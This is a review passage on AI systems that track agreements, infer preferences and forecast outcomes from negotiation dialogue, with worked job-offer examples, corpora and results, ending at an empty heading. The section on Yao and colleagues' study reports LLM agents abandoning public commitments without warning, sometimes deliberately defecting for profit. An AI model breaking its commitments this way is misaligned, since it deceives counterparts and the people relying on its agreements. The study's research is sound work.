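# AI systems that predict deals and preferences from negotiation dialogue, and the risks of relying on them

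## What these systems do and the bargaining terms they rely on

A negotiation support system is software that helps a person prepare for a negotiation, keep track of it, forecast how it will end or choose the next move. Some of these systems work from what the two sides write or say. Suppose a candidate is negotiating the terms of a job with an employer over chat. A panel beside the chat lists the terms both have accepted (so far only a June start), estimates a 70% chance of a deal, and ranks what seem to be the employer's priorities, with salary first, then the start date, then days in the office. It also suggests that the candidate ask for four remote days before discussing salary further.

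The candidate is invented, but researchers have built software for every part of that panel.

### From transcript to advice

These systems first turn a negotiation transcript into a record. *Agreement Tracking for Multi-Issue Negotiation Dialogues* (Mannekote, Dorr and Boyer, 2023) defines the record as a list of issues, each paired with the value both parties have accepted or with a blank. Each utterance also has a label for its function, called a dialogue act: offer, accept, reject or other. In one of the paper's sample dialogues, an employer and a candidate trade proposals on pension, hours, promotion and salary for ten turns. The final record holds only two entries, no company car and a salary of 90,000. A pension of 20% came up three times, but the two never agreed on it. The software has to look back across turns because a reply like "Sounds good" can't be interpreted without the offer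 it answers.

A forecast of whether the talks will end in a deal can draw on that record and on the pattern of offers. The estimate of priorities draws on the same dialogue. In *Opponent Modeling in Negotiation Dialogues by Related Data Adaptation*, Chawla and colleagues (2022) take one negotiator's perspective and try to predict the other's ranking of the issues from a partial dialogue, updating the prediction after each new utterance. Advice comes last and also requires the user's own preferences. Mistakes in earlier steps carry into later ones. If the record shows June as settled when the candidate only suggested it, the advice wrongly treats June as no longer available to trade.

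*From Overload to Convergence* (Parmar and Silpasuwanchai, 2026) describes a working display of this kind for a person bargaining as a tenant against GPT-4 as the landlord. Each row of a grid is an issue, such as the deposit or the pet policy, and each of the seven columns is an option. Green shading marks options that the landlord will probably accept and that suit the tenant. All seven options start out equally likely. If a perfectly consistent landlord then proposes option 4, that option gets a weight of 0.8, its two neighbours get 0.4 each and the other four get 0.1 each. Rescaling the weights to sum to one gives option 4 a probability of 40%, its neighbours 20% each and the others 5% each. A further factor marks down options outside the range of the landlord's past proposals. Below the grid, a coloured bar narrows as the range of likely agreements shrinks.

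Parmar and Silpasuwanchai chose the constants from pilot runs and design rules of thumb, so the 40% is a visual guide rather than a measured frequency. The grid estimates which options the landlord will take. Unlike the job candidate's panel, it does not estimate how much the landlord cares about one issue compared with another, because every issue in that study counts equally. In most real negotiations, some issues matter more than others, and much of the value comes from that difference.

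### Comparing deals: a job offer with three issues

To compare deals that differ on several issues at once, negotiation researchers give each deal a utility, a number expressing how much a party values it. The usual model is additive. *MiCRO for Multilateral Negotiations* (2025) gives it in its standard form:

U(x) = Σ wᵢ vᵢ(xᵢ)

Here x is a complete deal and xᵢ is its option on issue i. The function vᵢ scores that option between 0 and 1, and wᵢ is the issue weight, the share of the party's utility that depends on issue i. The weights sum to 1, so U is also between 0 and 1.

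The candidate and the employer have three issues to settle. They rank the options in opposite orders, and each option is worth 0, 0.5 or 1.

| Issue | Options, from worst to best for the candidate | Candidate's weight | Employer's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary | $90k, $100k, $110k | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Remote days per week | 0, 2, 4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Start date | June, July, August | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The obvious compromise is the middle of everything: $100k, two remote days, July. Each option scores 0.5 for both sides, so the deal is worth 0.5 to each. Now take $100k, four remote days and June:

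- Candidate: 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.7
- Employer: 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.6

Both do better, because the candidate gains 0.25 from the two extra remote days and loses 0.05 from the earlier start, while the employer gains 0.15 from the earlier start and loses 0.05 from the remote days. A change that makes at least one party better off and none worse off is a Pareto improvement. A deal that can't be improved in this way is Pareto optimal, or efficient.

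A party's outside option is what it will do if the talks fail. Negotiation handbooks call the best such option a BATNA, the best alternative to a negotiated agreement. It sets the party's reservation value, the worst deal it would accept, which in a price negotiation is a limit price. Suppose the candidate has a second job offer worth 0.45 on the candidate's own scale, and the employer has a second applicant worth 0.45 on the employer's. Each will then reject any deal worth less than 0.45 to them. The deals that both sides would accept form the zone of possible agreement, which here contains only seven of the 27 possible packages.

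| Salary | Remote days | Start | Candidate | Employer | Room for a Pareto improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $90k | 4 | June | 0.50 | 0.90 | no |
| $90k | 4 | July | 0.55 | 0.75 | no |
| $90k | 4 | August | 0.60 | 0.60 | yes |
| $100k | 2 | June | 0.45 | 0.65 | yes |
| $100k | 2 | July | 0.50 | 0.50 | yes |
| $100k | 4 | June | 0.70 | 0.60 | no |
| $100k | 4 | July | 0.75 | 0.45 | no |

Every efficient deal in the zone has four remote days. Discovering this is the integrative part of the negotiation, which determines how much value an agreement creates. The rest is distributive and determines who gets that value. Moving from $100k to $90k, with four days and June held fixed, takes 0.2 from the candidate and gives the employer 0.3, and efficiency alone doesn't determine whether they should do it. A score of 0.7 for the candidate and 0.6 for the employer also doesn't mean that the candidate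 "won", since each score is on its owner's private scale.

Within the zone of possible agreement, whether one term is acceptable can depend on another. For example, a salary of $90k might be acceptable only with four remote days. A grid with a separate green band for each issue, like the one in the rental study, cannot show that condition.

Two people may settle for the middle when a better deal exists, mostly because neither knows how much the other values each issue. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (Yang and Nyarko, 2026) explains the difficulty through incentives: both sides share the gains from disclosure, but whoever discloses bears the risk of exploitation. If a job candidate admits that remote work matters most, the employer may offer a lower salary in exchange for it. People also miss gains that require no sacrifice. Yang and Nyarko cite a meta-analysis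 of 32 studies in which, in about one in five agreements, the parties wanted the same outcome on an issue but failed to get it.

The additive formula cannot represent issues that depend on one another, which is the problem *Using utility graphs to search for Pareto-optimal outcomes* (2025) starts from. Suppose the candidate lives 300 miles away. A June start is easy with four remote days but close to impossible with none, because the candidate would have to move house first. The value of June therefore changes with the number of remote days, and no fixed set of weights can express that. Software that assumes additivity will misjudge the value of such packages even if every weight is correct.

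### From stated to inferred preferences

In the early systems, users typed in the weights themselves. The best documented of these systems is Inspire, which has run on the web since July 1996. Kersten and Noronha built it for research and teaching across countries, and describe it in *Supporting International Negotiation with a WWW-Based System* (1997). To prepare for a negotiation, a user rated the importance of each issue, then the options within each issue, and then scored a handful of complete packages that the system had selected. A linear regression then found the option values that best fitted the package scores. Kersten and Noronha assumed that interactions between issues were insignificant, so a preference like that of the distant candidate would end up in the regression's error term.

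With those numbers stored, Inspire could show users the utility of any offer as they drafted it and plot the whole exchange on their own utility scale. After a settlement, it checked the deal against both parties' utilities and, if the deal was inefficient, showed both of them better packages, though few pairs improved their deals this way. *Using computers to realize joint gains in negotiations* (Rangaswamy and Shell, 1997) describes a similar system from the same period, Negotiation Assistant, in which negotiators first analyse their own preferences and then take part in a structured exchange of offers that moves them toward trades that harm neither.

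Users' stated preferences were less stable than the method required. Kersten and Noronha noticed that some Inspire users kept revising their ratings, apparently to finish with a graph that showed high scores. According to Yang and Nyarko, participants in Rangaswamy and Shell's work reported that their preferences had shifted during the talks, which made packages computed from the old numbers unattractive. Inspire did not allow revisions after a deal was struck, because if one party changed its ratings then, an inefficient compromise could count as efficient and the process would end abruptly for the other party.

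The stored ratings also made prediction possible. In *Concession Curve Analysis for Inspire Negotiations*, Nastase (2006) used 3,063 recorded negotiations, treated the utilities of each person's successive offers as a curve, and trained a decision tree to predict from the curve's shape whether the pair would reach agreement. The tree predicted the outcome, but users had still stated their preferences themselves. Negoisst, a system at the University of Hohenheim, also relies on information from its users. They write free text but mark each message as, for example, a formal offer or an informal question, so the software does not have to classify it.

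Later researchers stopped using the forms and tried to infer preferences from the dialogue. *Let's Negotiate! A Survey of Negotiation Dialogue Systems* (Zhan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes three successive approaches: a simple frequency heuristic in 2015, hand-written linguistic rules that could handle an unfinished dialogue in 2018, and a trained ranking model by Chawla and colleagues in 2022. *Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation* (2026) presents a method that combines the numbers in the offers with signals that a language model extracts from the wording, and updates a probability estimate as both come in. The method's accuracy depends on the speakers being sincere.

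That is a large assumption in a negotiation. A system that infers preferences also needs only one user and a transcript, whereas Inspire needed both parties to fill in ratings. In the job example, the employer's weights of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3 appear in a table, but a real candidate's software would have to guess them, perhaps without the employer's knowledge, from remarks like "the budget is tight this year", which might be a fact about the budget or an opening move.

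### Advisor, coach, delegate and mediator

The same estimates can support quite different products, depending on who acts on them. *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) separates three roles by who takes the initiative and who decides.

An advisor would draft "$100k, four days, June" unprompted, and the candidate could send the draft, edit it or ignore it. With a coach, the candidate drafts the offer that takes the middle option on every term, and the software points out before the candidate sends it that an earlier start might be traded for two more remote days. A delegate makes the offer on the candidate's behalf. Zhu and colleagues find counterparts for all three in current products. An ordinary chatbot works as an advisor, study modes that make users reason first resemble a coach, and agent products that act without step-by-step approval are delegates. In their experiment,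 the role people preferred was not the one that served them best.

The labels are not quite standard. Yang and Nyarko use "coach" for software that reviews a negotiation afterward. The Program on Negotiation at Harvard describes a coach named ACE, which detects a negotiator's mistakes and gives targeted feedback. Outside the laboratory, people seem to have adopted AI as an advisor without anyone designing it for that role. In Law360's *How AI Became The 'Backseat Driver' In Settlement Talks*, attorneys say their clients' use of AI is ubiquitous and complain that it gives litigants unrealistic expectations of their claims.

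The fourth role is that of a neutral mediator. MIT Sloan's *4 seats AI can occupy at the negotiating table* summarises a framework by Jared Curhan of MIT and Jonathan Gratch of Vanderbilt that sorts systems by position: in front of a party, beside it, behind it, or between the parties, where the mediator sits. Inspire took this role briefly when it compared both sides' utilities after a settlement. Yang and Nyarko assign it to a language model that interviews each party in confidence after they reach a deal, then drafts a replacement that takes effect only if both accept. They call such an intermediary an information fiduciary, meaning that it owes duties to both parties and may not use what one discloses to that party's detriment. They argue for waiting until after the deal because a secret loses its bargaining value once the price is fixed. For example, a buyer can then admit to an urgent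 deadline because the seller can no longer use it to raise the price.

How the software should use an estimate also depends on its role. Suppose it has correctly worked out that the employer will reject any deal worth less than 0.45 to it. An advisor that maximises only the candidate's utility should then recommend $100k, four remote days and July, which gives the candidate 0.75 and the employer exactly 0.45. A mediator with the same information has no reason to prefer that deal to the one worth 0.7 and 0.6.

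## Dialogue data and the record of offers and agreements

A transcript of a real salary negotiation records what both sides wrote, but not what the employer would have paid or how much the candidate cared about working from home. Without that information, nobody can check an estimate of the employer's priorities or tell whether the two sides missed a better deal. So researchers mostly make their own data. They recruit paid participants online, give each one a private set of preferences, and pay a bonus that depends on the deal. The participants choose their own words, and the researchers know how much each outcome was worth to each participant.

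### How researchers collect negotiations with known payoffs

In *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), Lewis, Yarats and colleagues had pairs of crowd workers divide a handful of books, hats and balls over chat. Each worker saw private point values for the objects. The values were random, but the whole pool was always worth 10 points to each worker, and the two could never both score 10. Workers earned $0.15 per dialogue, plus $0.05 for a top score. At the end, each worker separately entered the split they thought they had agreed on, and if the entries conflicted, both scored zero.

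Players in this game have no reason to want a hat, so many of the chats are little more than an exchange of offers. *CaSiNo* (Chawla, Ramirez and colleagues, 2021) moved the task to a campsite, where two neighbours divide nine packages of food, water and firewood. Each player is assigned a random order of priority for the three goods, which makes a package worth 5, 4 or 3 points. Before negotiating, players draw on their own experience of camping to write down reasons that fit their assigned order, such as needing extra water for a long hike.

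JobInterview, the corpus closest to the job example, comes from *Dialogue Act-based Breakdown Detection in Negotiation Dialogues* (Yamaguchi, Iwasa and Fujita, 2021). Pairs playing recruiter and applicant bargain over hourly pay, days off, position, company and city. The issues are randomly weighted, and the value of a company depends on the position that comes with it. Each dialogue has 9,920 possible deals, compared with an average of 22.5 in DealOrNoDeal. The paper reports that 13.4% of the agreements in JobInterview were Pareto optimal, compared with 75% in DealOrNoDeal, so software that helps people find better trades has much more room to be useful in JobInterview.

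He, Chen and colleagues (2018) built CraigslistBargain, a corpus of price negotiations described in *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues*, by having workers play buyer and seller over 1,402 real listings from the classified-ads site Craigslist. Both saw the listing price, and the buyer also got a private target of 50%, 70% or 90% of it to aim for. The corpus contains thousands of negotiated prices but no true reservation values, meaning the most a buyer would pay or the least a seller would accept. For their own bots, He and colleagues set these limits by convention, at the listing price for the buyer and 70% of it for the seller.

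Two other corpora depart from this pattern. *The Negochat Corpus of Human-agent Negotiation Dialogues* (Konovalov, Artstein and colleagues) contains negotiations in which a person plays the employer and an automated agent plays the candidate. A hidden human operator translates the employer's messages into a formal language that the agent can process. *KODIS* (Hale, Rakshit and colleagues, 2025) covers a dispute instead of a new deal. A buyer claims to have received the wrong basketball jersey, the seller denies it, and each has reportedly posted bad reviews of the other. After reading this story, participants set their own preferences by dividing 100 points among four goals: the refund, the other side's review, their own review and an apology.

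| Corpus | Dialogues | What the parties settle | Reached agreement | What is labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DealOrNoDeal | 5,808 | Split of three types of object | 80.1% | Private values, final split |
| CraigslistBargain | 6,682 | Price of one item, sometimes with side offers | 74.9% | Buyer's target, final price, dialogue acts found by rules |
| JobInterview | 2,639 | Five job terms | 92.9% | Private weights, interim offers, final deal, dialogue acts found by rules |
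| CaSiNo | 1,030 | Split of three types of supplies | 96.5% | Priorities, final split, satisfaction, persuasion strategies in 396 dialogues |
| NegoChat | 105 | Six job terms | 65.7% | Offers, acceptances and rejections, with issue and value |
| KODIS | 2,405, of which 749 with GPT-4 | Refund, two reviews, apology | about 82% between people | Stated priorities, outcome, questionnaires, emotions scored by GPT-4o |

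Agreement rates reflect the rules of each task as much as the people negotiating. Yamaguchi and colleagues computed the rates for CraigslistBargain and JobInterview, and they think JobInterview's is higher because each participant could submit up to three interim offers. For DealOrNoDeal they count 6,251 dialogues and 76.2% agreement, which differs slightly from the original figures. Some recorded failures are too short to contain much negotiation. When the team dropped dialogues of fewer than three turns, the share of breakdowns in CraigslistBargain fell from about 25% to 18.9%.

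The rate of failure also varies with the kind of conflict. Walking away costs participants money in both CaSiNo and KODIS, but Hale and colleagues found that about 18% of the KODIS disputes ended that way, compared with 3.5% of the CaSiNo campsite negotiations. In the failed disputes, sellers tended to respond to the buyer's anger with anger. CaSiNo contains only about 36 failed negotiations, which gives a model very few examples for learning to recognize failure.

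### What the corpora leave out

The negotiations in these corpora have very small stakes. A CaSiNo player can earn at most about $3 on top of the base pay, and the DealOrNoDeal bonus is five cents. A job candidate negotiating between a $90k and a $100k salary has far more reason to bluff, stall or hide a weak outside option, so the corpora contain less of that behaviour than a model trained on them will encounter in use.

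Assigned preferences also stay fixed, because the payoff table does. Real preferences can shift during the talks, as Rangaswamy and Shell's participants reported, and Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that their design excludes this. KODIS is more natural in this respect, but not entirely, because its participants state their priorities only once, before the conversation. Their bonus also depends on those priorities, so a calculating participant could put the points on whatever looked easiest to win.

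Researchers also shaped how the participants talked. Before a CaSiNo negotiation, players watch a tutorial that tells them to open high, discuss their preferences and explain their needs. He et al. encouraged their workers to embellish the goods and add side offers. If people in these corpora reveal their priorities readily, it is partly because they were following instructions. A model that estimates preferences well on CaSiNo may do worse with an employer whose lawyer has advised against discussing preferences or needs.

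The participants are strangers, usually anonymous, who meet once. A buyer and a supplier with ten years of contracts behind them can settle a term with "same as last year", and a model could not learn what that refers to from any corpus in the table. Nearly all the dialogues are also single text chats between two parties. Of the 15 datasets in Zhan and colleagues' survey, four involve more than two parties (one of these has only ten dialogues) and two include anything besides text. A real hiring negotiation might start by email, move to a phone call and end in a draft contract. If the employer agrees to the four remote days on the phone, software with access only to the chat will still treat them as open.

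### Dialogue acts: what an utterance does

Every corpus in the table has a reliable record of how the talks ended, mostly because the participants entered the deal in a form or menu. The talks themselves exist only as text, so software has to build a record of them from dialogue acts.

He and colleagues write each act as an intent followed by its content. In one dialogue about a used television listed at $275, the buyer's suggestion of $150 becomes propose(150), and the seller's reply becomes counter(245). A short program assigns the labels using pattern matching and an ordered list of rules. The first price anyone mentions counts as a proposal, and a new price after that counts as a counteroffer. If an utterance fits several rules, the program applies the first matching rule in the list.

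The notation omits detail by design, including some terms of the deal. The seller's price of $245 included free delivery for a nearby buyer. The buyer then offered $225 with delivery included, and the seller agreed. The labels include the $225 but not the delivery. This omission does little harm in a bot that only needs to choose its next price, but it makes the labels an incomplete record of what the parties owe each other, because the seller also agreed to deliver.

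Keyword rules also make cruder mistakes. Yamaguchi and colleagues built theirs to detect talks heading for a breakdown, where the general flow matters more than any single term. Their sample dialogue shows why the same labels could not support a record of agreements. When the recruiter refuses a request with "I cannot do 5 days a week," the rules label this as a disagreement and also as a proposal, because it contains a digit. Earlier, the applicant complains about the pay, and the recruiter says "OK" before making a better offer. The rules label that "OK" as agreement, and they label the applicant's suggestion of working in Beijing only as a question.

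People do much better, at least with the literal content of an offer. Konovalov and colleagues report that two annotators who labelled the employers' messages in NegoChat had an agreement of 0.89 before reconciliation, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The researchers told the annotators to use the context. For example, "OK, let's move to pension fund" accepts the previous offer if it follows one, but only changes the subject if it follows a rejection. Judging intentions is harder. For the persuasion strategies in CaSiNo, the same measure ranges from 0.89 for arguments about another person's needs to 0.42 for empathy and attempts at coordination.

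Even careful annotators can record only what the labels allow. In a NegoChat sample, the employer offers a company car on the condition that the working hours are nine. The annotation lists the car and the nine hours as separate offers, both accepted by the candidate's "I agree", and doesn't record that one depends on the other. If the hours come up again later, the annotation won't show that the car could be affected. Konovalov and colleagues knew about this limit and chose simple labels because a program can learn them from a small corpus.

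### Keeping the record turn by turn

Agreement tracking builds on these labels and resembles the way a booking assistant keeps track of a restaurant request. But Mannekote and colleagues stress that a booking assistant follows only one person's wishes. In a negotiation, the software can't add one party's wish to the record of agreements until the other party accepts it, so it has to store open offers separately and match each reply to the right offer.

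Here is how that works for the candidate and the employer from the job example.

| Event | Offers still open | Terms agreed |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The employer proposes $100k, two remote days and a June start. | $100k, two days, June | none |
| 2. The candidate is happy with June but wants four remote days. | $100k, four days | June |
| 3. The employer can manage four days if the salary is $90k. | four days together with $90k | June |
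| 4. The candidate replies "OK, let me think about that." | four days together with $90k | June |
| 5. The candidate's lease turns out to run into July, so the candidate asks to start then. | four days together with $90k, July | none |
| 6. The employer agrees to July, and the candidate takes the $90k with four days. | none | $90k, four days, July |

At event 2 the candidate accepts one of the offer's three terms, rejects another and doesn't respond to the salary. A tracker that treats any friendly reply as acceptance of the whole offer would record agreement on two remote days, the term the candidate rejected. At event 3 the employer accepts four days, but only in exchange for another term, so the record has to keep the two terms linked. The "OK" at event 4 acknowledges the message but doesn't commit the candidate to anything.

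Event 5 removes June from the record, because the table drops a term as soon as either side stops accepting it. Another convention would keep June until the employer releases the candidate from it. Parties who treat each settled point as binding would want that rule, and the software should use the same rule as its users.

### What the 2023 baseline achieved

To train a tracker of this kind, Mannekote and colleagues needed dialogues with the agreed terms marked at every turn. They found only two suitable public corpora, one of which was behind a paywall. The other, NegoChat, had 105 dialogues and an automated candidate whose language was formulaic. They used GPT-3 to rephrase the utterances and called the result GPT-NegoChat. Human raters checked a tenth of it and judged the new wording more realistic in 78.4% of cases and faithful to the original meaning in 91.4%. In the other 8.6%, a label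 carried over from the old wording may no longer fit the new one.

They then fine-tuned Google's language model T5 in versions with 60 million and 220 million parameters. Because the dialogues average 34 turns, the model receives only the last few utterances and its own previous version of the record each time, and it outputs edits that add, delete or replace terms. The main measure, joint accuracy, counts a turn as correct only if the whole record matches, so a turn with one wrong entry out of six is counted as wrong.

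| Tracker | Joint accuracy | F1 score for entries |
|---|---|---|
| T5, 220M, trained on booking dialogues only | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| T5, 220M, trained on GPT-NegoChat only | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| T5, 220M, trained on booking dialogues, then GPT-NegoChat | 0.56 | 0.83 |
| Hand-written rules, given the correct acts and values | 0.50 | 0.85 |

The best model had a completely correct record at 56% of turns. The F1 score is much higher because it gives credit for the entries a tracker gets right even if others are wrong.

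The rule-based tracker in the last row did not have to interpret any language, because Mannekote and colleagues supplied the correct act and value for every utterance, yet it still got half of the turns wrong. They conclude that combining the acts over several turns is itself difficult. That seems right, but the rules were also crude. As published, the rules move a whole set of pending offers into the record after an acceptance, although the paper's own definition allows for partial acceptance. They clear both sides' pending offers after a rejection, and they never remove an agreed term. Even with perfect labels, these rules would handle events 2 and 5 in the exchange above poorly. Better rules might have scored well above 0.50, so that figure does not establish a ceiling on what correct labels can achieve.

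Mannekote and colleagues suspect that most of the model's errors were missed agreements rather than invented ones, but they do not report a count of errors by type. They infer this from the effect of adding a second training task, in which the model learned to tell correct updates to the record from wrong ones. That task should mainly discourage invented agreements, but joint accuracy changed little, from 0.56 to 0.54.

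These results are dated. The model was tiny by present standards and learned from at most about 70 negotiations at a time, and GPT-3 had polished the language. The scores show that tracking is a separate skill from reading single sentences, and that training on restaurant bookings helps with it but is far from enough. They are a poor guide to how a current language model would do with the same transcripts.

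### When the parties themselves lose track

A more recent study, *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (Yao, Zou and Hawkins, 2026), examines grounding in negotiations between language models. Grounding is the process by which people in a conversation make sure they understand each other well enough for their purpose. In the study, two AI agents share a stock of resources, such as ten units of wood, ten of stone and six of gold, and each has private projects that need particular combinations. They exchange up to five messages each and then submit their purchases separately. If together they request more of any resource than the stock contains, both get nothing for that round. The agents ran on Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash, and they played 720 four-round games.

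Each model could find the best allocation on its own when it had all the information, but pairs of models overdrew the stock in 15.7% of the 2,880 rounds, often after they seemed to have agreed on everything. Yao and colleagues used other language models as judges to label what went wrong. The judges found what the paper calls agreement abandonment in 17.1% of all rounds and in 41.7% of the overdrawn ones. In some of these cases, an agent proposed a split and then worked out a new one in its private reasoning without referring to its proposal. In others, an agent dropped its commitment when it found a more profitable option.

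The label covers any clear public commitment that an agent later breaks without warning, even if the other side never accepted it. It also includes both forgetting and deliberate defection, which Yao and colleagues say they have not yet separated. When they showed one pair of models each other's projects from the start, misunderstandings almost vanished, but the rate of abandonment fell only from 14.8% to 13.8%. They did not test flagship models or pairs of people. Even if a tracker records every agreed term correctly, an AI delegate bargaining for the other side may still submit something else.

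The judges themselves are relevant here because spotting a broken commitment is close to what an agreement tracker has to do. Yao and colleagues compared the judges' labels with human labels on 40 rounds. Cohen's kappa, another measure of agreement beyond chance, ranged from 0.30 to 0.79 depending on the label.

| Label | Rounds marked by people | Rounds marked by the model | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
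| Threatening language | 2 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 0.79 |
| Agreement abandonment | 8 of 40 | 9 of 40 | 0.63 |
| Misaligned mental models | 16 of 40 | 15 of 40 | 0.53 |
| Recovery from a misunderstanding | 6 of 40 | 16 of 40 | 0.30 |

A kappa of 0.63 is respectable, but it depends on about eight positive cases, so a few different judgements would change it noticeably. The judges could also see the final purchases and work backwards, which live software cannot do. The last row is more worrying for anyone who wants to use such a model as a tracker. The model found repaired misunderstandings in 16 rounds, while people found them in six. In a live negotiation, a tracker that made this kind of error would mark a point as cleared up while the two sides still meant different things by it.

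### How one wrong entry spreads

A tracker that builds each new record from the last one cannot automatically recover from a mistake. Suppose it misses the candidate's acceptance of a June start date at event 2, the kind of error that Mannekote and colleagues think is most common. A few turns later, the acceptance has dropped out of the window of recent utterances, and the tracker's main evidence about the start date is its own incorrect record.

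If the trouble with the lease never arises, the talks continue with the June start date settled. Neither side mentions the date again because there is nothing left to discuss about it. The software still counts it as open, so its forecast starts from too few settled issues. The estimate of the employer's priorities is affected more, because a simple estimator that counts how often a party brings up each issue will treat the silence as a sign of indifference. For example, it might reduce the employer's weight for the start date from 0.3 to zero and add the difference to salary, raising that weight from 0.6 to 0.9.

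The advice follows from those numbers because, with $100k and four remote days, the employer appears to lose nothing by moving the start from June to August, and the change is worth 0.1 more to the candidate.

| Deal | Candidate | Employer, as estimated | Employer, in fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100k, four days, June | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| $100k, four days, August | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.30 |

The employer's second applicant is worth 0.45, so the software predicts that the employer will accept either deal and recommends the one with August. But the employer would turn it down. The candidate may also lose some goodwill by reopening a point the employer considered closed, even if the talks continue.

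The candidate knows that June was settled, so if the panel lists the agreed terms, the candidate can easily spot the gap and fill it in. The inflated salary weight is much harder to notice. Correcting the entry only helps if the software then goes back to event 2 and recalculates everything it inferred from the employer's silence.

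## Predicting whether a deal will be reached, and at what price

The panel in the job example shows a 70% chance of a deal. It could also show the salary the two sides will probably settle on, which is a separate forecast. The first forecast is the probability of an agreement, given the dialogue so far. The second is the expected terms if the two sides agree, since talks that fail have no final salary.

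A negotiator usually needs to predict both whether a deal will be reached and at what price. Suppose the likely deal is worth 0.6 to a job candidate who has a second offer worth 0.45. With a 70% chance of a deal, continuing to negotiate is worth 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.45 = 0.555. With a 20% chance, it is worth 0.48, only slightly more than the second offer, which may expire in the meantime.

### From dialogue to forecast

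Forecasting software can use the words of a negotiation or its dialogue acts, which are labels such as "offer" or "refusal" that summarize what each statement does. Three refusals in a row are a bad sign whatever the subject. The software can also use the sequence of offers, which shows how fast the gap is closing, and timing, such as slow replies and approaching deadlines. A recording adds pitch, pauses and who does most of the talking.

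The simplest way to turn such evidence into a probability is logistic regression:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

Each x is a measurement from the dialogue, each w is its weight, and b sets the starting point. In an invented example for the job talks, b is 2, each refusal counts −0.6, and each $1,000 between the two salary offers counts −0.04. With two refusals and a gap of $10,000, z is 2 − 1.2 − 0.4 = 0.4, and the chance of a deal is about 60%. A third refusal would lower it to 45%. Training adjusts the weights so that the formula gives high probabilities to the outcomes that occurred in past dialogues.

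A sum of counts ignores order, so it can't distinguish a refusal followed by an acceptance from the reverse. A recurrent neural network avoids this by reading the turns in sequence and updating an internal summary after each one. BERT, a language model from 2018, takes in the whole text at once, and researchers fine-tune it on dialogues with known outcomes. Newer models can make the forecast by answering a plain question. Manzoor, Ascarza and Netzer (2025), in *Learning When to Quit in Sales Conversations*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to answer yes or no when asked whether a call would end in a sale. They used the model's probability for "no" as the risk of failure. A price forecast is a number instead, and training penalises its distance from the true price.

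### Early studies of voice and price

One early forecast used negotiators' voices rather than their words. In *Thin slices of negotiation* (2007), Curhan, Pentland and colleagues recorded 56 pairs of MBA students playing a middle manager and a vice president bargaining over an eight-issue job package. Software measured four features of each voice in the first five minutes of a 45-minute session: share of speaking time, variation in emphasis (which the researchers called "stress"), influence on the other person's turn-taking, and "mirroring", meaning quick exchanges of words like "OK" and "yup".

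In the 46 usable pairs, these features explained 30% of the variance in the middle managers' points and 27% in the vice presidents'. Middle managers scored lower when their own voices showed more stress and higher when the vice president's did. The features explained only 9% of the variance in the pair's joint points, so they were of little use for predicting whether the two would find good trades. The study did not test whether the features could predict if a pair would reach a deal.

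The 30% may also overstate how well these measurements would predict new negotiations. Curhan and colleagues selected from eight measurements per pair, then reported how well the selected ones fitted the same 46 pairs they had used to choose them. In a sample of that size, a regression on eight columns of random numbers would explain about 18% of the variance on average. Their stepwise procedure kept fewer than eight measurements, but it chose them for how well they fitted this sample. They did not test the model on new negotiations, which would be needed to show how well it forecasts.

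In *Exploring Early Prediction of Buyer-Seller Negotiation Outcomes*, Chawla, Lucas and colleagues (2020) tested their price-prediction models on new negotiations. They used CraigslistBargain dialogues that had ended in agreement and gave the models the first 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of the messages, plus the listing price and the buyer's private target. A prediction counted as correct if it was within 10% of the agreed price. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions in 630 test dialogues.

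| Method | 20% seen | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average discount, ignoring the dialogue | 56.7 | 56.7 | 56.7 | 56.7 | 56.7 |
| Random forest, using category, target and latest prices | 65.8 | 66.3 | 74.8 | 86.0 | 87.6 |
| The same, plus language features | 67.2 | 69.1 | 75.3 | 88.8 | 89.5 |
| BERT ensemble | 66.6 | 68.9 | 74.3 | 91.7 | 92.5 |

The method in the first row applies the average discount in the training data to every listing. It gets more than half of the prices right without using the dialogue, so a model's score is informative mainly as a gain over this baseline. The random forest, which averages many decision trees, gains about nine points from the buyer's target, the product category and any prices in the first fifth of the dialogue. Adding language features helps much less, by 0.5 to 2.8 points. With the first fifth of the dialogue, they add 1.4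 points, or about nine negotiations out of 630.

### Forecasting from the offers alone

If the numbers matter that much, software might be able to predict outcomes without the words. An early attempt was Nastase's decision tree for Inspire, which used the pattern of a user's offers. More recently, in *Predicting the Outcome of Ongoing Automated Negotiations*, Florijn, Tijdeman and colleagues (2026) forecast the results of 8,500 simulated negotiations between software agents.

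Their method places every offer on the user's own utility scale. Suppose the candidate's last three proposals were worth 0.95, 0.90 and 0.85 to the candidate, and the employer's were worth 0.35, 0.40 and 0.45. If both trends continue, they meet after four more rounds, at 0.65. If only three rounds remain, the method predicts no deal. Real offers don't change this steadily, so the software generates many possible continuations of each trend and counts how many pairs cross before the deadline. If 700 out of 1,000 cross, it estimates a 70% chance of agreement. The crossing points also give a range of likely values for the deal.

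The software's predictions were less accurate when the agreement was further away. With data from only ten rounds, its average error on the utility scale was 0.05 if the agreement was fewer than 20 rounds away and 0.13 if it was more than 70 away. Guessing the midpoint between the two opening offers gave errors of 0.10 and 0.17, respectively. Predicting the exact deal was harder. The best version without information about the opponent placed the actual deal among the likeliest 15% of the 3,072 possible deals, or about 460 deals, in 63% of cases.

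These agents had a fixed deadline of 100 rounds, and many conceded according to a formula. People make far fewer offers. A DealOrNoDeal chat lasts five turns on average and a JobInterview chat about 13, which leaves few offers to extrapolate from. Florijn and colleagues suggest combining their method with models that read text, which seems the right approach for human negotiations.

### Detecting a breakdown

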